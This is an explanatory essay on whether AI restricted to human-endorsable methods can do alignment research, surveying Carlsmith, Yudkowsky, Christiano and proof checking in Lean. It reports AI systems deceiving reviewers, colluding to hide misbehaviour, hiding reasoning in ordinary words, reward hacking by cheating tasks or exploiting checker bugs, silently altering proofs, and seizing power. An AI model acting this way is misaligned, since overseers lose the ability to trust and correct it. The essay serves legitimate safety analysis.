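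The two loops show why safety work needs AI labor, but not that this labor would be enough. Carlsmith argues that if human researchers could solve alignment given enough time, then AI systems that matched the best of them could too, because they would supply more of the same labor. Building such systems should also be easier for people than doing all the research themselves. Carlsmith adds that a very large number of modest improvements by people and AI systems might do as much for safety as a single brilliant achievement, and that an AI that is superhuman only in scale is well suited to making them.

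The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risk from superintelligence, reject the condition. In early 2024 they held that humanity should make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. If they are right, even a million AI researchers at the level of today's human experts could not solve the problem. The disagreement is about how hard the problem is, so counting researchers cannot settle it.

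The best-known attempt to act on the labor premise began in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply the researcher's work. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team would then ask the automated researcher to work out how to align superintelligence.

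The plan for aligning the automated researcher itself had three parts. First, AI systems would help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, and the team would study how a model trained on work people can judge behaves on work they cannot. Second, automated searches would look for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Third, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods could detect them. Because the plan relied on AI help in judging work, it exceeded the strict limit on methods and fell into grade 3. OpenAI gave itself four years, until mid-2027, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

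The team lasted less than a year. TIME reported in 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded it and that Leike had left in May, accusing the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. This is evidence about how a company under commercial pressure treats its promises, but only weak evidence about whether an automated researcher could have done the job. It does weaken any version of the case that assumes the investment will be made, because a method that is good enough in principle can still fail if nobody pays to use it at the necessary scale.

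Leike remained optimistic after moving to Anthropic. In a later essay, he argues that developers are aligning existing AI fairly well, and that if they become really confident in its alignment, they could use an AI somewhat short of superintelligence to put thousands of researcher-years into the problem within a few months. *Jan Leike*, a page of an Astral Codex Ten wiki, summarizes the essay and agrees that this approach is the best hope, but notes that it assumes current models are deeply rather than superficially aligned, and that some AI will be both simple enough to align fully and smart enough to do useful research on aligning superintelligence.

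### New ideas that come with an explanation

An AI limited to endorsable methods could still come up with new ideas. This matters because more labor is not enough if the work depends on an idea that nobody has had. When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah introduced MONA, they wrote that an AI trained with it could find a new strategy and explain to humans why it should work.

An explanation helps because finding an idea is usually harder than judging it. Suppose an AI considers 100,000 ways to detect whether a model is hiding its aims and discards all but five. Reviewers see only those five, each with an argument and a prediction about what an experiment would show. They might never have found any of the five themselves, but they can still recognize one as good. It took Einstein to come up with general relativity, but other physicists could study his argument and see that the theory explained a known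 oddity in Mercury's orbit. An AI could have comparable insights and stay within grade 2, as long as it could explain them equally well.

Some superhuman abilities do not come with an explanation of this kind. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people want an AI's written reasoning to reach superhuman results, show how the AI really reached them, and be readable by humans, but that they can have only two of the three. Gwern's example is a chess endgame table, a database of the best moves in positions with few pieces left. It plays perfectly, but no short explanation covers all its decisions, because there are too many positions and no simple rule behind them. Gwern also points out that as AlphaGo improved, it agreed with human experts' moves more often, until it surpassed the experts and began to agree with them less.

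Another participant in that discussion replied that people will eventually want superhuman ability but do not need it in the near term, and in particular do not need it for "a huge amount of AI safety research". Developers could therefore choose reasoning that is both accurate and readable, and accept an AI at about human level. The participant thought this might be a good improvement on the present situation.

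The reply drops the claim that superhuman ideas can be explained and relies instead on the human-like character of the work and the quantity of labor. The case for endorsable methods can therefore hold even if Gwern is right, but only for research that human-level thinkers could do. It also depends on developers restraining themselves to human-level AI when they could build something stronger. The participant found that prospect scary but not impossible.

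### One small step at a time

Human-level research might be enough to align even a superintelligence, because the work can be done in steps. Karnofsky describes the optimists' picture, in which people train AI systems that are together slightly more capable than humans, make sure these are aligned, and use them to train slightly stronger systems safely. OpenAI's 2023 plan to "iteratively align superintelligence" has the same structure.

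This approach could still work after a sudden breakthrough. If someone discovered a much more powerful training algorithm, a developer could run it with little computing power and get a system only a bit stronger than the ones it already trusted. Karnofsky found this argument plausible and knew of no counterargument. The developer would still have to be willing to limit the algorithm this way, and so would any competitor that had it.

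At each step, the overseers have to keep up with the system they oversee. Karnofsky thought AI systems could help with this even if they were not better than humans overall. To catch another AI in a deception, a system needs only the unusual abilities that made the deception possible, and a similar AI is likely to have them. But two AI systems might collude, with one hiding the other's misbehavior in the hope that powerful AI will reward it later. He regarded the likelihood of advanced collusion as a major open question.

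The meaning of "endorsable" also changes as the approach proceeds. Early on, a competent person can judge a proposal from its explanation alone. Some generations later, people may need help from earlier AI systems to understand the explanation, which moves the work from grade 2 to grade 3 and lets small errors add up. If each of 20 generations had an independent 1% chance of a dangerous fault that its overseers missed, the chance of at least one such fault would be about 18%. The premise therefore requires either very reliable checks or later generations that find and repair earlier mistakes.

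Connor Leahy and colleagues made a more basic objection in 2024, which Carlsmith quotes. They think people must achieve alignment before they can safely use AI to help with it. Defenders can answer that the first AI helpers need not be perfectly aligned if they are too weak, or too closely guarded, to do catastrophic harm, but this answer requires AI that is useful before it is dangerous.

### A window of useful but safe capability

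Carlsmith calls this level of capability the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". An AI in the sweet spot is capable enough to greatly improve safety research, risk evaluation or people's ability to restrain AI development, provided developers can get it to help. It also has no realistic way of taking power from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and do a great deal of safety work before anyone builds stronger AI.

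Different uses may have different windows. For example, AI might be able to help negotiators reach an agreement well before it can do alignment research. People can also raise a window's upper limit by improving their precautions. Better computer security would make it harder for an AI to copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, and AI could help provide that security.

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny think it is safer to hand safety research over to less capable models, so they suggest improving the particular skills this research needs, including skill at messy conceptual questions, while raising general ability as little as possible. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* opposes the idea but praises them for admitting that some acceleration of general capabilities may be unavoidable. The proposal would help only if the needed skills can improve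 much faster than the dangerous ones.

Carlsmith's window does not require a limit on methods, and adding one has mixed effects. The limit does little to raise the window's upper edge, because that edge depends on what an AI could do if it tried to take over, and training on approval mainly affects what the AI learns to try. It may even raise the lower edge, because an AI that has lost some useful ability must be stronger in other respects before it can help. But the limit also makes the AI less likely to produce safety research that scores well and is wrong. Such research could lead people to trust the next generation too soon. The limit may matter most above the window, where an AI could take over and people have to rely on it not wanting to.

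There may be no window in which AI is capable enough to help with safety research but not yet dangerous. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a human-level automated alignment researcher is already an artificial general intelligence, so OpenAI's plan begins with the kind of system it is supposed to make safe. This objection is strongest against an AI that can do everything a human researcher does, and weaker against one that runs experiments and checks code but cannot form and carry out its own plans in the outside world. Carlsmith considers it unclear whether a usable window exists, and thinks it might not last long if it does.

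Staying in the window would take cooperation, since one developer's restraint does not stop the others. Farquhar hopes that a coalition will form behind a design that is good enough, rather than one that maximizes capability. People might support such a design if they were confident that it would still give them the benefits they want from AI. Farquhar calls this a hope and a gamble. A coalition is also easier to hold together if its members give up little capability by joining.

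Carlsmith also names three basic objections to using AI for safety. If people cannot tell good safety research from bad, they can't rely on an AI's explanations to separate sound new ideas from persuasive mistakes. If an AI wants power, it may sabotage safety research while working normally on other tasks, in which case more copies will add little useful labor. And if an AI capable enough to help is also capable enough to take over, people cannot proceed by small, safe steps. Carlsmith takes all three seriously but does not think they justify giving up on AI labor before anyone has made an extremely serious effort to use it for alignment research.

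Either of two timing problems would also defeat the plan, even if endorsable methods could eventually have done all the necessary research. AI might learn to speed up the development of more capable AI long before it is good at alignment research, in which case the safety work would start late. Even if both abilities arrived together, AI might pass through the window too quickly for anyone to use it.

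Karnofsky suggested that Magma might try limited AI systems, meaning ones that are particularly unlikely to be dangerous. He thought they might be able to improve cybersecurity, and might even find unexpected insights into alignment if they learned from a mature research process. He considered it conceivable but not very likely that they could achieve everything Magma needed, which would leave the world in good shape almost regardless of its other problems. Limited systems might still help without doing the whole job, since by his account even a modest success in alignment research would reduce the danger from both Magma's AI and everyone else's.

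## The case that recognizable methods are not enough

A modest reduction in danger helps little if another developer builds a lethal AI six months later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this point to argue against weak but safe AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous could not stop other people from building a dangerous one, while an AI strong enough to stop them would act on plans that people cannot check. People would therefore have to trust the stronger AI, and in his view nobody knows how to make an AI that powerful trustworthy.

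If an AI limited to endorsable methods is safe because it is weak, it can't do enough to reduce AI risk. Yudkowsky compares such systems to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing about a competitor building dangerous AI.

He would accept a powerful AI that did the necessary job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks people could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts. But he expects them to have far less time, and only one attempt once AI is able to kill everyone.

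### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that prevents everyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. His usual example is using an AI to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and chose it as a slight overestimate of how drastic the act would have to be. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that everyone dies if AI that can do science and engineering spreads widely, so the first developer's obvious use for such an AI is to stop other developers from building it.

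Applied to AI limited to endorsable methods, the argument has four premises:

1. Soon after one developer can build an AI able to destroy the world, several others can too, and one of them will.
2. Only a pivotal act can prevent this.
3. No AI that is safe because it is weak can carry out a pivotal act.
4. People cannot check the plans of an AI that could.

Yudkowsky guesses that five other developers would catch up within two years. He thinks restraint by the leading companies would only postpone the danger unless progress in chips and algorithms stopped everywhere. The capability is very likely to spread, and OpenAI expects it to. Whether a latecomer's AI would destroy the world is less clear, because that depends on the defenses it faces. A system that could overrun the world of 2022 might fail in a world where stronger systems already guard the computers, laboratories and power grids.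 Yudkowsky would answer that no such protection is good enough.

He thinks weak AI cannot perform a pivotal act, because if it could, people would have performed one already. They haven't, because the developers they would have to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. So they must need an AI that can work out things people can't.

This inference does not account for limited labor. People leave undone many jobs they know how to do, such as rewriting the world's old and insecure software, because the work would take too many programmers too long. A million copies of a competent programmer could do that job using only ideas that humans would recognize. Our present inability to do something is therefore poor evidence that it requires superhuman insight. But rivals can run a million copies too, so extra labor helps most with work whose benefits last whatever rivals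 do, such as finding an alignment method, which remains available to everyone once found.

### Whether people can check the plans

Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. A stronger AI considers options they don't, and its actions affect a world they only partly understand. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air would come out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew at the time. They could build it and feel the cold air, but they couldn't tell whether the fluid inside was poisonous.

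Foreseeing every effect of a plan is a much stricter requirement than seeing that the plan is good. An official can approve a bridge without predicting everything that will happen on it, because the official relies on known principles and on the engineer not trying to hide a flaw. An AI might try to hide one. If reviewers wrongly approve one harmful plan in a thousand, they will nearly always catch an engineer's honest mistake. But an AI that considers 10,000 harmful plans and can predict the reviewers' decisions will find about ten that pass.

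Yudkowsky's claim about checking is therefore strong if the AI is trying to get past the reviewers, and much weaker if it isn't. MONA removes only part of an AI's incentive to deceive its reviewers.

### Christiano's replies

The most influential response came from Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts much of Yudkowsky's view. He thinks AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking power from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that a policy of not building powerful AI would be very hard to achieve. He disagrees mainly about what AI can do for safety before such a takeover, though he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them at length.

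Christiano thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. Aligned AI can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. For example, if trusted systems have already secured the easily hacked computers and taken the easy profits, a new unaligned AI has fewer resources to grow with. None of these has to be decisive alone. Christiano adds that a company with enough power to restrict everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

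This means a limited AI no longer has to end the danger with a single action, and endorsable methods could contribute to all three kinds of work. But many small contributions can still add up to too little, and the essay does not estimate their combined effect.

Christiano also expects AI to help with alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. Systems will first make small contributions by generating ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. By the time they can double the pace of AI research in general, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. If so, Yudkowsky is wrong to expect that an AI will rapidly improve itself to a lethal level before it has contributed much to anything else. Christiano grants that faster alignment research may still fail.

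Christiano gives two reasons to expect useful work without superhuman insight. AI systems are fast and cheap, so they could transform the world while understanding much of it less well than people do. Developers could also train them on small tasks with quick feedback and combine many of them in large projects, so that no single system would have to go straight from safe exercises to inventing a new technology alone. He wrote that such systems would make human contributions to alignment obsolete, but later retracted this. People would still have to do part of the work, and their speed would limit the pace of the whole effort.

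He says that in practically every field, research is much easier to verify than to produce, so he thinks Yudkowsky's pessimism about checking AI contributions to alignment is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. Experience in other fields is good evidence about checking work by colleagues who want to get things right, but weaker evidence about checking work by an AI that has learned what its reviewers miss.

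Christiano thinks recognizable methods could do a great deal of good early on and still fall behind later, and he does not defend limiting AI to them permanently. One difficulty he considers serious is that human-style scientific reasoning, even when automated, may be much less efficient than training a neural network to find a model of the world that nobody can read. He also notes that most known ways of training an AI to answer questions beyond human reach seem to work only for questions people could answer with a lot more computing power, and answering those may not always be enough.

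### The dispute after 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding.

The book applies the dilemma to alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that one able to solve it "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They say people should not build an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses before they know how to align it. This version of the dilemma does not depend on the idea of a pivotal act, so Christiano's objection to that idea does not refute it.

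*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, argues that the work doesn't need an AI smarter than any genius. It says that agents people can trust with machine learning research projects of about a year would be enough. Many copies could together outperform the best human researchers, and the reply argues that there is no reason to expect a thousand copies of a trustworthy researcher to suddenly want to take over. Their first job would be to build a slightly more capable successor that people could also trust.

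The post suggests two ways for agents that can do 12-month projects to train one that can do 24-month projects. Many of them could jointly grade the new agent's work. Or they could collect difficult forecasting questions from the past and withhold the answers from the new agent, which would let them grade work they couldn't have done themselves. The second way is outcome-based supervision, so a developer who used it would give up the limit to human-endorsable methods at the first handover. The post's optimism therefore does not show that those methods are enough.

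A commenter on the post objected that an agent people can trust with a year of research is already most of a solution to alignment. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than holding it and the graders couldn't tell the difference. The commenter expects AI to learn in the same way to make arguments for alignment plans that only look sound. The commenter added that Anthropic's Claude models still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, even though a program can often detect cheating on such tasks.

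A discussion titled *Can an AI do our alignment homework for us* argues that any AI smart enough to be truly dangerous is smart enough to solve alignment, so the open question is whether people can use it safely before alignment is solved. Staying in Carlsmith's window would avoid this problem. But a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) warns that developers could find it hard to stop at a system that is not much better than humans at research, because a jump to superintelligence may follow unless someone interrupts it.

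Other critics of the book questioned how much its argument can establish. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats the matter as open. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, implying that no evidence could refute the book's claims. Christiano made a similar complaint in 2022, when he asked Yudkowsky for predictions that would come out differently if Yudkowsky were wrong.

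The complaint has some force against claims about what AI will do just before it takes over, but the claim that people cannot check work beyond their own ability can be tested now. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* mentions Zvi Mowshowitz's proposal to test whether an ordinary person with AI help could reliably judge graduate-level economics or the quality of poetry. If the person could do this even when some of the AI helpers were trying to mislead them, the claim would be much less convincing. If they could not, the people who plan to supervise superhuman researchers would have to explain why their case was different.

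### An untested method with no second try

Using AI to solve alignment could be a bad plan even if nobody can say exactly where it would fail. In *Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous*, Dickens (2025) argues that companies with this plan intend to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a technique nobody has used before, and that if they fail, everyone dies. Dickens compares them to engineers building a rocket out of wood who have no theory of what material could survive the burning fuel, but who point out that they have progressed from maple to oak.

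Dickens later added that the plan would be dangerous even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy. In 1769, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam machines had never needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. The mistake was easy to fix as long as the driver survived the crash. A superintelligence might have an equally simple fault that none of its weaker predecessors had revealed.

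Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first attempt where failure would be fatal, but he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments. For instance, researchers can study small models that behave deceptively and find out which methods expose them. Similarly, a developer could hide a flaw in a weak model, ask AI researchers to align it using only endorsable methods, and see whether human reviewers notice when the work is bad.

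Such rehearsals would partly test the method. They are better at showing that it fails than that it will succeed, because the final use involves an AI more capable than any in the rehearsals. Increasing capability in small steps makes that last step smaller, but it still can't be repeated. The objection also applies to human researchers working without AI help, who have never aligned a superintelligence either, though they could have more time if everyone else waited.

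### Capable, faithful and readable

Checking would be easier if people could read how an AI reached its conclusions. But in a comment on an Alignment Forum post, Gwern argues that an AI's written reasoning cannot be superhuman, faithful and readable all at once. If so, people who insist on superhuman results must accept either an accurate record that they cannot follow in detail or a readable explanation that doesn't describe how the AI actually reached them.

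Gwern's second reason, besides the limited room in a short text, is that training on results can give ordinary words a hidden use. Suppose reviewers reward a model for short, correct answers, and it has to multiply 42 by 42. By chance, it might tend to choose the larger of two candidate answers after writing "an" and the smaller after writing "a". If this sometimes leads to the right answer, training strengthens the habit, and more such habits can form a code that lets the model calculate within an ordinary-looking sentence. Gwern also pointed to an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model to multiply five-digit numbers without writing any steps, so reasoning can disappear from the text entirely.

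Gwern's main example, the chess endgame table, shows that some superhuman abilities have no short and complete explanation. People therefore could not understand every superhuman skill, however well the AI explained it.

People can still have good reason to trust such a skill. A program fills in the table by starting from positions that are already checkmate and working backward, one move at a time. Anyone who knows the rules can follow this procedure and see that it must give correct answers, so they can endorse the method without understanding why a particular move wins. The people who train a neural network on results also understand the training procedure, but they have no comparable proof that what the network learned is correct.

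The example also doesn't show that alignment research resembles an endgame table. Researchers mostly look for general principles, which are useful because each covers many cases in a short statement. Some parts of research may still resemble the table. For example, a superhuman ability to judge which of five hundred experiments is worth running might rest on thousands of faint clues that nobody could summarize.

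People also don't always need a faithful record. A mathematician may find a proof in a dream and write it out in a different order, and others can still check it. If people can verify the argument for an alignment method on its own, it matters little how the AI found it. The record matters when people want to know why the AI chose to show them this argument rather than another, or whether it noticed a flaw and didn't mention it. An AI limited to endorsable methods can therefore avoid the trilemma where its arguments are complete, but not where people have to trust its honesty or judgment.

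### What follows if they are not enough

"Not enough" can mean that AI limited to human-endorsable methods is too weak for the job, or that the limit does not make it safe. Neither implies that people should build superhuman AI. People who think endorsable methods are insufficient have drawn three different conclusions.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes argues that process-based supervision greatly reduces an AI's capability and does not address a harder problem, which is that an AI might behave well throughout training and turn on people only when it expects to win. To think well between proposals, an AI has to plan ahead, know its own weaknesses and predict what its overseers will say. An AI with dangerous aims could use the same skills against the overseers. Byrnes concludes that developers should work on what AI systems want.

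One way to change an AI's aims would be to give it fake opportunities to seize power and penalize it whenever it takes one. It is hard to make the AI dislike seizing power and not just getting caught. If developers could do this reliably, they would have much less need to restrict the AI's methods. But Yudkowsky thinks nobody has a general way to give an AI particular motives or to confirm that it has them. A developer who stops restricting the AI's methods before finding one would lose that protection without gaining another.

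Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone should stop research toward superintelligence. Soares argues for an international ban in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why building superintelligence means human extinction with Nate Soares*, and MIRI's website for the book credits its governance team with help on a draft treaty. A ban would have to stop both chips and algorithms from improving anywhere to meet the condition Yudkowsky set in 2022. It would also need a way to check that countries comply.

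The proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing weak can stop other developers. A working treaty would stop them, and people could negotiate one without superhuman AI. AI limited to endorsable methods might then be enough to help bring about and maintain a halt, even if it could never align a superintelligence. In 2022, Christiano thought success through ordinary policy would be historically unusual, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving by any route.

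Stopping AI development does not solve alignment either. A participant in the discussion about alignment homework noted that if people would fail to check human safety research even with plenty of time, they would also fail to solve various problems during a long pause. The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares suggests a shorter halt during which AI systems do research, since a year of automated research might be worth more than ten years of human research. This would be a good use of a pause only if people could tell which results were sound.

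The remaining conclusion is to accept the risk. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* sets out the best case for this, although it opposes the plan. A company might admit that its method has a good chance of killing everyone, but argue that if it doesn't build superintelligence, another company will, with an even worse method.

Suppose a careful company's superintelligence would have a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a careless company's would have a 60% chance. If the careful company's success would prevent the careless one from building anything dangerous, going first cuts the risk from 60% to 30%. If the careless company would go ahead regardless, and the two risks are independent, the total risk rises to 72%, higher than if the careful company had built nothing. The case for going first therefore depends on the first superintelligence protecting the world from the next one, and a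 company that makes this case has to explain how that would happen.

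## Using methods humans cannot foresee when the result can be checked

Yudkowsky's dilemma depends on people being unable to check what a powerful AI gives them, but people can check some work that they could never have produced. This suggests a third position on the limit, which is to let an AI search for a solution by any method but accept the solution only if people or a trusted program can confirm that it is correct. People could then use the AI's superhuman insight without having to trust the AI. On the scale of endorsability, this position allows grade 4 but not grade 5.

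How much this helps depends on how much of the work can be reliably checked. Mathematics has the best checks, and AI systems settled several famous mathematical problems in 2026.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone wants to split 8051 into two smaller factors. They could try dividing it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. A cleverer person might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, and that check is just as convincing if the answer came from a lucky guess or from a machine with bad intentions.

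The gap between finding a number's factors and checking them widens as the number grows. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, finding them again from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second (*Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, 2024). The two primes are a certificate, extra information that turns a hard question into an easy check. Similarly, *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) proves a precise version of the common belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies.

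For example, in July 2026 an AI helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, which is well known in algebra. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. If a number called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, the map can be undone within a small enough region around any point. The conjecture was that the whole map can then be undone.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. A patient student could confirm this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an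 entry dated the day of the announcement.

The mathematician Terence Tao calculated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that 1,299 coefficients have to vanish for the determinant to be constant, while a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search was therefore very unlikely to find the map.

People could rely on the counterexample before they had any explanation for it. Within a day, mathematicians had worked out much of why it exists. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, which correspond to the three points that map to the same point. Tao still had no fully satisfying explanation for one step.

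### What a proof checker does

Most mathematical results have no certificate as short as three points. Their certificate is a proof, and an AI's proof may be too long for anyone to read. People can then use a program called a proof checker. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as both a programming language and a tool for writing formal proofs. It comes with Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

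Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A user writes the statement and the proof in Lean's language. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a part of Lean called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from an axiom or an earlier result by an allowed rule.

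The largest test of this so far came on November 20, 2026, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, from 1859, is about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had made the proof over months of work with Anthropic's model Claude. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and came without a paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

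A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had gone through four checks that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed the week before.

1. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already put this statement into Mathlib and vetted it.
2. The code has to compile without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
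3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof must not exploit a fault in Lean. Several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it too.

Only the first check requires anyone to judge what the mathematics means, and it involves reading a few lines and the definitions behind them rather than all 17 million lines. Computers can do the other checks. The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI had helped produce the proof. That would be a weakness if nobody else had repeated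 them.

The fourth check matters more for an AI's proofs than for a person's. Lean has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a proof of something false. A human mathematician would rarely hit on such a bug by accident, but an AI rewarded for getting proofs accepted has an incentive to look for one, which would be ordinary reward hacking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a proof of a false statement, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

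A more ordinary mistake is to misread what someone has proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. TheHigherGeometer (2026), who posts about mathematics on Mastodon, quotes Buzzard's finding that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's title result answers a question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code proved more than it does, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it proved the main theorem.

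Checking the result also doesn't cover what an AI does while searching, or what its output does to the computer that reads it. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their final checks on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Developers who let an AI search by any method therefore still have to isolate it, which gets harder as the AI becomes more capable.

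### A proof settles only its own statement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time (blowup). On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can.

Roughly 10,000 AI agents worked at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on this problem. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to put it into Lean and check it. No human overseer could have approved the steps one by one, but the Lean check made that unnecessary, at least for deciding whether the theorem is true.

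But the theorem concerns a fluid that a smooth outside force keeps pushing. The official prize problem included this version, so the proof resolved it. The proof left open whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the force the crux of the announcement. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup without a force in November, again with heavy use of AI and a Lean version. Their proof established a different statement rather than fixing a flaw in the first proof, and checking the proofs in Lean could not have shown which statement people cared about.

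Checking a theorem doesn't check the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without mentioning it. Lean accepted the result, and a careless user could have concluded that the original proof was sound.

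Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's work. At one point the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the nearest Lean result needs five. Elsewhere the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct. They say that Lean has not confirmed the written proof, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Asking an AI to explain an inscrutable result may therefore not produce a method humans can endorse, because the explanation could be false even if the result is certain.

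Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks Alpöge's November results by how well people have "digested" them. The Euler proof, which concerns fluids without viscosity, had a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes paper was readable in principle but needed rewriting, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis existed only in Lean. Mathematicians can rely on all three while they wait for an explanation.

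### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using proofs to make AI systems themselves safe. Because even a superintelligence cannot prove something false, they argue, people could let an untrusted AI write a program along with a proof that it meets their requirements, and run the program only if a simple checker accepts the proof.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

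- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

Suppose an AI designs the program that controls an insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how a patient's blood sugar responds to food, exercise and insulin. The specification allows only a tiny probability that blood sugar falls to a dangerously low level. The verifier then confirms that the program meets this requirement for every patient whose body behaves as the equations describe, even if the AI found the program by a method nobody understands.

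The main objection is that nobody can prove the first two parts correct. If the patient starts taking a drug that changes how the body responds to insulin, the patient may die even though the proof is valid. The specification can also leave something out, since a pump that never gives insulin would meet this one. A powerful search makes both problems worse. A human engineer would rarely choose a design that happens to exploit an error in the equations, but an AI that compares millions of designs may choose one because it exploits the error. If the AI also writes the specification, it can choose one that is easy to meet, much as the agent in MONA's programming experiment wrote easy tests for itself.

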